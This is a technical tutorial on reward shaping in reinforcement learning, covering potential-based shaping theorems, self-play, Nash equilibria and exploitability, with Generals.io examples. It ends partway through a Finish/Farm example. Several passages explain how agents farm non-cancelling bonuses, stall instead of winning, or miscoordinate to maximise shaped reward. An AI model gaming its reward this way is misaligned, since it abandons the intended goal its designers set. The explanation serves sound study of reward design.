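# Shaping rewards that do not telescope, and whether they change the optimal policy in self-play

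## Terminal rewards, dense rewards and self-play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most numerical reward. In a game, the natural reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. Agents learn slowly from results alone, so designers often add small rewards during play, such as for damaging an opponent or taking its territory. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up training, but it can also produce an agent that is good at collecting the small rewards and poor at winning. The risk depends largely on whether the added rewards cancel out over a whole game, which is harder to work out and to check when the agent trains by playing against itself.

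The browser strategy game Generals.io is simple enough to illustrate the terms. Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Armies grow over time and spread from cell to cell. When two armies fight, the smaller is subtracted from the larger, so ten attackers against six defenders leave four attackers. Some cells hold castles, which produce extra troops. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and their neighbours. A player wins by capturing the enemy general.

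The *state*, written s, is the complete situation at one moment, including who owns each cell, how many units stand on it, and where the generals are. An *action* is one move, such as sending half the units on a cell one step north. A *policy* is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on what it has seen so far. An *episode* is one game from start to finish.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive turns, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a win at turn 50 is worth about 0.61 and a win at turn 200 about 0.13. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that γ can be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move,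 and that discounting pushes players to win sooner. For a single learner, an *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy can beat from any state.

### Why a result alone is hard to learn from

A new agent plays almost at random. On a full-size Generals.io map the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and a random player almost never finds the enemy's. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) cuts games off at 2,048 turns and gives both sides 0, so a beginner on the full map would get a long run of zeros. A typical algorithm makes an action more likely when it led to a better outcome than expected, so the agent can't learn from a run of identical outcomes. When it finally wins, every move it made in that game is credited with the same +1, including the mistakes.

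The problem also occurs outside games. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports it in language-model agents that work through tasks over several turns. Training on a pass/fail reward left the model worse than before in four of five runs, while a graded reward improved it in four of five. Cutting the graded reward down to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of its advantage over pass/fail, so fine detail in the reward mattered very little. The pass/fail reward did worse because it scored every failed attempt the same.

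Designers supply that difference with a *dense* reward, which arrives often, unlike the *sparse* reward at the end. Dense rewards usually measure damage, territory, material or progress towards a goal. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play in the team game Dota 2, used dense hand-designed rewards. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) gave its Generals.io agent a signal built from the ratio of its land, army and castle counts to the enemy's. The result of the game remains the *terminal reward*, or true reward. The added reward is the *shaping term*, written F, and the agent trains on the sum of the two, the *shaped reward*.

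Shaping is one of several ways to help an agent learn from sparse rewards. Straka and colleagues instead trained their agent on wins and losses alone. They first placed the generals only 2 to 6 cells apart, where even clumsy play sometimes wins, and widened the distance in stages as the agent improved. The agent went on to beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. So a game whose rewards seem too sparse to learn from may only need an easier starting position, without the risks of shaping. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that rewards for closing the distance to a goal can bias the agent towards inferior strategies or create false local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist.

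### When the added rewards cancel

Suppose a designer wants to encourage a Generals.io agent to hold territory and tracks its land lead, the number of cells it owns minus the number its opponent owns. Over three stretches of play, the lead goes from 0 to 3, falls to 1, and rises to 4. The designer could add every change in the lead, positive or negative, to the agent's reward, or add only the gains.

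| Land lead | Pay for every change | Pay for gains only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 3 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 → 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 → 4 | +3 | +3 |
| Total | +4 | +6 |

The middle column adds up to the final lead minus the starting lead, 4 − 0, because every intermediate number is added once and subtracted once. Such a sum is called *telescoping*. A steady climb from 0 to 4 would also earn 4. In the right-hand column, the total depends on the route. An agent can exploit this by letting its lead rise to 3 and fall to 0 over and over, which is called *farming*. It collects 3 on each round trip, for as long as the game lasts, without coming any closer to the enemy general.

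In his lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) states the requirement in terms of loops. If play returns to a state it has already visited, the added rewards along the way must sum to zero. In his example of a failure, a robot footballer gets a bonus for reaching the ball, so it can earn more by vibrating next to the ball and touching it repeatedly than by trying to score.

With discounting, rewards for plain changes in the lead no longer cancel. If γ = 0.9, a lead of 4 that arrives in the first of three steps earns 4, but the same lead in the third step earns only 3.24. *Potential-based shaping* fixes this by assigning each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential* (here the land lead), and giving a reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on each move from s to the next state s′. Both routes then total 2.916, which is 4 discounted over three steps. This method provably leaves a single learner's optimal policies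 unchanged. The sum still depends on the final position, so a careful designer sets the potential of a finished game to zero, which makes the total identical for every game from the same start. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the formula, and the cancellation is then only approximate.

The effect of a shaping term that does not telescope depends partly on its size. In Generals.io a player can capture at most one cell per turn, so a bonus of 0.0001 per capture adds at most about 0.2 over a game of 2,048 turns. A win and a loss differ by 2, so an agent that maximises its total reward would not give up a certain win for that bonus, though it might delay the win to capture more cells. At 0.01 per capture the maximum is about 20, and the bonus can outweigh the result of the game.

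### Playing against oneself

*Self-play* is training in which the opponents are the current agent or earlier copies of it. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe its best-known results in Go, chess, poker and video games. Straka and colleagues used the simplest version, in which one network controls both sides, so the opponent is always the latest version of the agent. Other systems keep a pool of earlier copies. Either way, the opponent improves along with the learner, so nobody has to supply a strong one.

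Two-player Generals.io is a *zero-sum* game because the winner's +1 and the loser's −1 add up to zero. With a shaping term based on the land lead, the game stays zero-sum if gains are rewarded and losses are penalized equally, but not if only gains are rewarded. In that case, when the lead swings by 3 towards one player and then back, each player receives 3. Both agents can then keep collecting reward by trading the same cells forever, and two copies of one policy could easily learn to do this.

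Self-play also makes it less clear what "optimal" means. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner facing fixed opponents has an ordinary single-agent problem, and its optimal policy is a *best response*, the policy that earns the most against those opponents. But the best response depends on the opponent. An early rush beats a player who leaves the general unguarded and fails against one who defends well, so there may be no policy that is best against everybody. Littman's answer was to judge each policy by its worst result against any opponent.

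For two players in a zero-sum game, that standard leads to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) loosely describes equilibria as "the best responses to the best responses". In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option at random a third of the time, because a clever opponent can beat any fixed choice. This guarantees an average of zero against anyone. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same shift from maximising expected reward with one agent to equilibrium with several. With a single player, the two are the same. In a game, "the optimal policy" has to mean either a best response to a stated opponent or an equilibrium policy, so a claim that shaping preserves the optimal policy needs to specify which.

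*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by the terminal reward a best-responding opponent can gain against it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) defines exploitability for all players together, as the sum of what each could earn by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. In a zero-sum game, that sum is zero exactly when the players are at an equilibrium.

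Littman's experiment with a tiny football game, played on a 4-by-5 grid, shows how much this measure can reveal. He trained one agent with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against another Q-learner. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. He then froze the agent and trained a challenger to beat it, and the agent won none of its games against that challenger. An agent trained with his minimax method, which assumes the worst about the opponent, won only 53.7% against the hand-written player but 37.5% against its own challenger. An equilibrium policy would have broken even against its challenger.

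Exploitability is hard to measure in large games, so developers often report an *Elo rating* instead. This scale, taken from competitive chess, summarizes a player's results in one number. A 200-point lead over an opponent predicts a score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts about 91%. On the public Generals.io ladder, Straka and colleagues' agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and ranked first when they recomputed Elo over every ranked game of the period. These results are strong evidence of how well the agent plays against the opponents it faced, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against the opponent best able to exploit it. A single number also cannot represent what Zhang and colleagues call non-transitive games, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one player always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, they will end up with equal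 ratings, although each loses every game to one of the others.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the shaping term changes the optimum depends on the reward and the rules of the game, and no training run can settle the question. To answer it, one compares the best policies under the shaped reward with those under the terminal reward, for both best responses and equilibria. If the term telescopes, one can often derive the answer mathematically in advance. Otherwise, the optimum may change, depending on the game and the size of the bonus.

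A shaping term that changes the optimal policy may not change the trained agent, because the agent may never discover the loop that would let it farm the added reward, or training may stop before farming increases its return. Shaping can also change what an agent learns when it leaves the optimum unchanged. In the experiments of *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, self-play without shaping settled on an aggressive style that experienced defenders could hold off. Adding a potential-based term, which in theory should have left the best policies the same, produced a more patient agent that won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. Garrido-Merchán points out that an equilibrium is a consistency condition, which describes where no player would want to change strategy but does not guarantee that a learning rule will get there. When an agent does chase the added reward, the typical symptom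 is *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the shaped reward while the terminal result stalls or falls.

Shaped reward can rise just as well in a failing run as in a healthy one, so its curve doesn't distinguish them. The win rate in self-play doesn't either, because in a symmetric zero-sum game a policy that plays its own copy averages zero, whether it plays well or only farms the shaped reward. Testing against outside opponents is more informative, and training a challenger to beat the frozen agent, as in Littman's test, is more informative still. But the challenger may be too weak to find a weakness that exists. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* includes a hardness result showing that, in the worst case, learning a best response is computationally harder than learning an equilibrium.

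## What is proved for a single learner

Much has been proved about whether a shaping term changes the best policy for one learner in a fixed environment. The standard model of such an environment is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor introduced above, plus the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A game against fixed opponents fits this model. The central theorem dates from 1999 and relies on a cancellation that takes only a few lines to write out.

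### Why the sum collapses

Take an episode of n moves that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Potential-based shaping pays γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first move, γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) on the next, and so on. The return discounts each later payment by one more factor of γ, so the shaping total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ).

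Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can influence γⁿΦ(sₙ), because its play helps decide where and when the episode ends, but not −Φ(s₀), because the start state is set before its first move. The γⁿΦ(sₙ) term disappears in two cases. It is exactly zero if the designer gives every finished game a potential of zero. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term shrinks towards zero as γⁿ does, provided the potential is bounded. A land lead on a 23-by-23 map is bounded because it can't exceed 529. In both cases the shaping total is −Φ(s₀), a constant.

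This holds in each individual episode, whatever policy the agent follows and whatever random events occur. It also holds when the shaping uses information the agent can't see. For example, a designer can compute the land lead in Generals.io from the full map, including the cells that fog hides from the player, and the shaping terms still cancel. Both sides start with one cell, so the lead starts at 0 and the shaping adds up to 0 in every game.

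The same result holds for single decisions. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, shows that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every Q-value in state s, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. This is true for any policy, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the terminal reward.

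Shaping leaves all these comparisons unchanged but can still help by changing what the learner believes early on. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is each state's true value under optimal play, because every state in the shaped problem is then worth zero and the agent can pick the best action by looking one move ahead. Parr notes that a poor guess can slow learning and waste exploration, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. First guesses can also affect the policy the learner has when training stops, which is consistent with the more patient style of the potential-shaped Generals.io agent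 described earlier.

### The theorem and its converse

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves two statements about adding a shaping term F to the reward of a Markov decision process.

- *Sufficiency.* If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the original reward, and vice versa. This holds for all transition probabilities and all original rewards.
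- *Necessity.* If F does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward for which an optimal policy under the shaped reward is not optimal under the original one.

The necessity half means that no other kind of term is safe in *every* environment. A term of another kind may still be harmless in the particular game a designer cares about. The paper's abstract allows for such exceptions when "further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

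*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014), which extends the theorem to several players, uses a three-state counterexample modelled on the 1999 proof. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where nothing more happens, or take a detour through s₂. If the shaping reward F is potential-based, both routes collect the same total shaping. If it is not, some states exist for which the totals differ by an amount Δ. Suppose the detour collects 0.1 more. The proof then sets the original reward to half of that, 0.05, for the direct route and to zero for the detour. The direct route is better by 0.05 under the original reward, but the detour is better by the same amount under the shaped reward.

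The argument works because whoever constructs the example can choose the reward after seeing F. If the direct route had a reward of 1, a surplus of 0.1 on the detour would not have changed the optimal policy. In a real game, the rules and the terminal reward are already fixed, so the counterexample may have no equivalent there. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the earlier necessity proofs all depend on specially constructed environments. He also notes that a designer who knows the transition probabilities could tune a term of another form to leave the policy unchanged.

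Some partial knowledge of the environment doesn't help, though. The 1999 proof assumes that any state might follow any other, which is far from true on a map where armies move one cell at a time. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) covers the case where the designer knows which moves are possible but not their probabilities. For example, the designer might know that a robot on a grid can't jump across the room, but not where the walls are. The paper proves that bounded potentials are still the only terms that are always safe, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. "Safe" here still means safe for every possible original reward, so knowing the actual rewards may be enough to justify another kind of term.

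*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each particular task. The condition for shaping terms is short enough to derive here.

### The exact condition for a given environment

Write J(π) for the expected terminal return of a policy π and S(π) for the expected discounted total of its shaping rewards. Let π* be optimal under the terminal reward. It stays optimal under the shaped reward exactly when J(π*) + S(π*) is at least J(π) + S(π) for every other policy π. Rearranged, this is

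S(π) − S(π*) ≤ J(π*) − J(π) for every policy π.

The left side is the shaping reward a policy gains by departing from π*, and the right side is the terminal return it loses. π* remains optimal if no policy gains more than it loses. For π* to be optimal from every state, the inequality must hold from every state. Potential-based shaping always satisfies the inequality because the left side is zero.

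If some worse policy makes the two sides equal, π* is still optimal, but so is that policy, and training may end with either. To rule this out, the inequality must be strict for every policy that was originally worse. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give a version of this condition that applies to one action at a time. All the originally optimal policies must earn equal totals under the shaped reward, and any originally suboptimal action must remain strictly worse than the best, assuming that the agent plays an originally optimal policy afterwards. They prove that every non-trivial environment has terms that satisfy these requirements without being potential-based, and they use this result to build one of the methods for converting bonuses described in a later section.

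Checking the condition exactly requires the values of the best policies, which training is supposed to find. It is easier to bound the shaping total. For the bonus of 0.0001 per captured cell in Generals.io, the bound was about 0.2, so a policy whose terminal return is more than 0.2 below the best can't overtake it. Without discounting, 0.2 is a tenth of the difference between a win and a loss, or ten percentage points of winning probability. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an agent that wins 85% of its games when it could have won 95%, although a shortfall that large would require a very favourable map.

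### Winning now or waiting

A small example shows where the condition fails. Suppose an agent can win on its next move. Winning pays 1 and ends the game. The agent can also wait for a step, which pays a bonus c and leaves it in the same position. If it waits k steps and then wins, it collects γᵏ for the win and

c + γc + … + γᵏ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

in bonuses. With γ = 0.99, the totals for three sizes of bonus are as follows.

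| Steps waited | Terminal return | Total, c = 0.005 | Total, c = 0.01 | Total, c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.683 | 1 | 1.634 |
| Forever | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Waiting one step reduces the value of the win from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 1 − γ = 0.01. The agent should therefore win immediately if the bonus c is smaller than 0.01. If c is larger, it should wait, and since it faces the same choice after each wait, it should wait forever. At c = 0.02, waiting forever is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, twice as much as winning immediately, so the best policy under the shaped reward never wins a game. In terms of the exact condition, this policy gains 2 in shaping and loses 1 in terminal return. At c = 0.01, every policy has a return of exactly 1, which is the tie described above.

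The threshold of 1 − γ shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, a bonus above 0.001 makes waiting better. Without discounting, delaying a reward does not reduce its value, so any positive bonus makes waiting better.

Delaying a win also loses less reward when the win is further away. A win 200 turns ahead is worth about 0.13, so postponing it by one turn loses only about 0.0013. A capture bonus of 0.005 would never make it worthwhile to put off a win that is one move away. But it would outweigh the loss from a one-turn detour 200 turns before the win, if the agent earned no other bonuses along the way. Testing a bonus only in positions close to the end of the game would miss this effect.

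Now suppose the shaping comes from a potential. Let the waiting position have potential Φ and the finished game potential 0. Winning immediately earns γ × 0 − Φ = −Φ in shaping. Each wait earns γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ, and waiting forever adds up to −(1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = −Φ. The shaping total is the same either way, so the return from winning immediately is still 1 higher than the return from waiting forever, for any value of Φ.

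A designer can keep the bonus of 0.02 per wait by setting Φ = −2, which also adds 2 to the reward for winning. Waiting forever is still worth 2, but winning immediately is now worth 3. The original bonus was harmful because it had no matching reward when the game ended.

### Potentials that fail to cancel

A designer may intend to use a potential and still end up with a shaping term that changes the best policy. One common cause is how the potential is set in final states. In an example by Grześ, an agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, entering the first gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore does better by choosing the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it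 is in practically every application.

The same error in Generals.io would reward a larger land lead at the end of the game. Suppose the potential is 0.01 times the land lead, with no discounting. If a finished game keeps its potential, a win with a lead of 10 cells is worth 1.1, a win with a lead of 150 is worth 2.5, and a loss with a lead of 150 is worth 0.5. Giving finished games a potential of zero brings both wins back to 1 and the loss back to −1.

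Cancelling only the last shaping payment does not solve the problem, because the sum then ends at the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on how the agent played. Grześ suggested this fix in earlier work and later showed why it fails. Giving all finished games the same nonzero potential C works only without discounting. With discounting, the leftover term γⁿC depends on the length of the game, so a positive C rewards finishing early and a negative C rewards stalling.

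If training cuts games off at a fixed turn, the last position reached is a final state for that episode, and Grześ shows that its potential has to be zero too. The same position can keep its usual potential in games that pass through it and continue. Without this correction, an agent that can't force a win before the cut-off has a reason to maximize its land lead at that moment.

The other common cause is the missing discount mentioned earlier, where the shaping pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) although the learner discounts its return by γ. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

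Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets cancels over the episode. The remainder, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an extra reward on every step for being in a state with high potential. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, it comes to 1.084 for the early land lead and 0.324 for the late one, which is what the two routes earned beyond the correct 2.916.

A reward with a factor of 1 − γ can matter even when that factor is small, because the reward recurs on every step. In the waiting example, let the position have a potential of 1.5, such as a land lead of 150 cells at 0.01 each. Under the plain difference, waiting earns 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 on every step. Winning earns 1 from the result and 0 − 1.5 from shaping, or −0.5 in total. The agent should therefore wait forever, even though the designer has correctly set the final potential to zero. With the discount, both choices would collect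 a total of −1.5 from shaping, and winning would again be better by 1.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used such a mismatch and reported little practical effect. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. The reward was the undiscounted change in a potential built from finished tasks, elapsed time and rule violations. In most experiments the learners used a discount factor of 0.95, so the mismatch added 0.05Φ(s′) on every step. Ritz and colleagues called the impact "negligible (at least in our case)", citing a further experiment in which the learners used a discount factor of 1.0, matching the reward, and each episode ended in a state with zero potential.

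That experiment is weak evidence that the mismatch is harmless. It also introduced an emergency signal that the agents had to obey, and the team did not run the same task with both settings. The changes in potential made up the agents' whole reward, so there was no original optimum for the mismatch to displace. Ritz and colleagues add that the deep neural networks they trained are not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any case. The result suggests that training can still work with a mismatch of this size, but it doesn't show that the best policy stays the same, and the waiting example proves that it can change.

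Bahrpeyma (2026) observes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential, while many current systems revise their shaping as they learn. An extension of the theorem allows the potential to depend on time, with F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). The terms still cancel because the value added when the agent arrives in a state is the same value subtracted on its next move. If the program updates Φ in between and subtracts the new value instead, the difference stays in the total.

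### Loops, routes and gradients

A designer may start with a bonus F rather than a potential, and want to know whether any potential could produce it. Without discounting, such a potential exists exactly when F sums to zero around every loop of states, which is the loop requirement from Parr's slides.

If F is a difference in potential, it sums to zero around every loop because the differences cancel. Conversely, if F sums to zero around every loop and play can get from any state to any other, we can give a reference state potential 0 and define the potential of every other state as the sum of F along any route to it from the reference state. The choice of route doesn't matter, because two routes to the same state can be completed into loops by the same route back, and both loops sum to zero. The change in this potential on every move equals F.

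Klassen gives the example of a cyclist who moves along a row of states towards a goal with a reward of 100, where each move has a reward of −1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. This changes the total reward for going one step forward and one step back from −2 to 1, so without discounting, shuttling back and forth forever is better than reaching the goal. The loop sum of F is 3, so no potential could have produced this bonus. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the loop sum is zero and the total reward for the round trip is −2 again. The potential is then 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row.

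Many games never return to exactly the same state, for instance because the state includes a turn counter. These games have no ordinary loops, so every bonus would pass the test, including those that change the best policy. The condition then has to cover loops in which some moves run backwards, with the sign of F reversed. In practice this means comparing two routes with the same start and end. If the total bonus differs between them, no potential produces F.

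The loop test needs a different correction when rewards are discounted. Under a proper potential, a loop of m moves from state s back to s has a discounted total of γᵐΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is usually not zero. The waiting example with Φ = −2 is a one-move loop that gives a shaping reward of 0.02 each time, and it is harmless because winning gives the same discounted total as waiting forever. A nonzero loop total therefore doesn't prove that a discounted shaping term can change the optimal policy. Comparing two routes still works if they have the same start, end and length, because both totals then equal γᵐΦ(end) − Φ(start).

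Jenner and colleagues show that this is a version of an idea from physics. The work needed to lift a weight from the floor to a shelf against gravity depends only on the two heights, not on the path. Physicists call such a force *conservative*, and it can be written as the gradient of a potential. The gradient is the rate at which the potential changes in each direction. Jenner and colleagues define the gradient of Φ on a move from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The discounted return corresponds to the work done along a path. A reward is conservative if all infinite paths from the same starting state have the same return, and they prove that this holds exactly when the reward is the gradient of a bounded potential.

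Physics also has a local test for conservative forces, the *curl*, which Jenner and colleagues adapt to rewards. They take two routes of two moves each, with the same start and end, and subtract one route's discounted total reward from the other's. If the reward comes from a potential, the difference is always zero. Suppose for simplicity that the state is just the land lead. On one route the lead goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0, and on the other it stays at 0 for both moves. A bonus for gains alone gives 3 on the first route and 0 on the second, so its curl is 3 and it can't come from a potential. With γ = 0.9, the correct shaping term gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the rise and, after discounting, 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 for the fall, so both routes total zero.

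A single nonzero curl shows that a term isn't potential-based, so it is useful for testing reward code. Jenner and colleagues prove that zero curl everywhere implies a potential if, in addition, any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common next state. Most games don't satisfy this condition. If one move wins the game and another leaves the win many turns away, the two can't lead to the same state one move later. Testing such a game requires comparing longer routes, including some that win quickly and some that win late.

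## What is proved for games between learners

When the opponents learn too, the agent no longer faces a fixed Markov decision process. The standard model is then a *stochastic game*. Like a Markov decision process, it has states and a discount factor, but every player chooses an action at each step, the combined choice determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player has its own reward. Because a game may have no policy that is best against every opponent, the results for games are about whether a shaping term adds or removes Nash equilibria.

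### Why the equilibria stay the same

Suppose two players each have their own potential, Φ₁ and Φ₂. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can earn more by switching policies while the other's policy stays fixed. With the second player's policy fixed, the first faces an ordinary single-learner problem, so the cancellation from the previous section applies, and its shaping rewards add up to −Φ₁(s₀) whichever policy it uses. Shaping therefore doesn't change how much the first player would gain by switching. The same holds for the second player, whose shaping rewards add up to −Φ₂(s₀).

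Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave this proof for any number of players. The proof treats each player separately, so the potentials can differ between players, and some players can have no shaping. Shaping changes each player's return by a constant that does not depend on anyone's policy. It therefore preserves best responses to any opponent as well as exact equilibria, and exploitability is the same whether one calculates it from the shaped or the terminal reward.

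Garrido-Merchán works through the same shift for two agents and stresses that each potential must depend on the state alone, not on the other agents' actions. A potential based on the land lead in Generals.io meets this condition even though it counts the opponent's cells, because those cells are part of the state. A reward for another player's success does not meet it, which he illustrates with the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, a single defection gives each 5, and mutual defection gives each 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Garrido-Merchán accepts that a designer may want this, but says they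 should report it as a change to the problem, not as a way of solving it faster.

Two conditions from the single-learner case carry over. The first is that every final state must have a potential of zero, which Lu and colleagues require. Devlin and Kudenko's proof instead covers endless episodes. The second applies when potentials change during learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that earlier proofs assume each state's potential stays fixed. Using the agent's latest estimate of its winning chances as the potential breaks this assumption, so the designer needs the time-dependent form of shaping described in the previous section.

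### The converse and its limits

Lu and colleagues instead prove the result with payoff tables, one for each player in each state, which list the player's Q-value for every combination of actions. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from every entry in player i's table for state s, as it does from a single learner's Q-values, so the equilibria stay the same.

They also prove a converse, which Devlin and Kudenko had not attempted. If the shaping terms are not potential-based, there may be transition probabilities and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. Their counterexample is the three-state detour from the previous section, in which player 1 chooses the route and the other players' actions do not affect where play goes. The proof therefore shows that no other kind of term preserves equilibria in every stochastic game, but it involves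 no interaction between the players. Other terms can also fail in zero-sum games, because player 1 would still change its choice if one added a second player with the opposite rewards.

As with a single learner, an existing equilibrium can survive a shaping term that does not telescope if no player gains more shaping reward by switching policy than it loses in terminal return. In a game, though, the term can also create new equilibria, which this condition does not rule out.

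If a player's shaping total always lies in a range of width B, then at any equilibrium of the shaped game, the player can raise its terminal return by at most B by switching policy. The switch can't raise its shaped return, so any gain in terminal return must come with at least as large a drop in its shaping total, and that drop can't exceed B. For the bonus of 0.0001 per captured cell in Generals.io, B is about 0.2, so an agent in equilibrium with a copy of itself under that bonus has an exploitability of at most about 0.2. At 0.01 per capture, B is about 20, and the limit is useless because exploitability in this game can't exceed 1.

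### Which equilibrium learning reaches

Devlin and Kudenko prove that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values also holds when several agents learn at once. An agent's initial Q-values change which actions it tries, and therefore what the other agents experience and learn. If the game has several equilibria, shaping may change which one the agents reach.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. The equilibria are to take the safe branch, or to take the risky branch and coordinate on either of the two actions. They trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

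| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome (10) in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours coordinating | The best outcome in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours miscoordinating | The safe branch; the best outcome in 0% of cases |
| Bonus for miscoordinating, not potential-based | Miscoordination (−10) |

The misleading potential rewarded the agents for moving towards miscoordination, then subtracted that reward on the next move. The agents never settled on miscoordinating, but they learned to avoid the risky branch. They converged after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents trained without shaping, so fast convergence did not indicate a good result.

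The bonus in the last row gave 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for miscoordinating. The total shaped reward was therefore 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for miscoordinating, 10 + 10 = 20 for coordinating, and still 9 for the safe branch. The agents learned to miscoordinate, which had the highest shaped reward but the lowest true reward. The theorem rules out this outcome for potential-based shaping, but it does not rule out a drop in true reward from 10 for coordinating to 9 for the safe branch.

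The choice of equilibrium matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, as Lu and colleagues note. Every equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, although some may take more advantage of weak opponents than others.

However, trained agents may not reach an equilibrium. If none of the games were drawn, the unshaped Generals.io agent that lost 71.9% of its games to the potential-shaped one had an exploitability of at least 0.719 − 0.281, or about 0.44. Shaping changed how far training got, which the theorem allows. In later runs by Straka and colleagues, the shaped agents' average lead shrank from 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training to 90 after 48, which is consistent with shaping mostly providing a head start.

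### A bonus that both players can collect

A bonus without a potential can create a new equilibrium, as in the following game. At each step, two players simultaneously choose Finish or Farm. If only one finishes, that player wins and gets +1, while the other gets −1. If both finish, each wins half the time, for an average of 0. If both farm, each collects a bonus of 0.02 and the game continues. The discount factor is 0.99.

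Without the bonus, Finish is always the better choice. Against a player who finishes, it gives 0 instead of −1. Against a player who farms, it gives 1 immediately, while farming gives at most 0.99, from a win one step later. The only equilibrium is for both players to finish on the first step.

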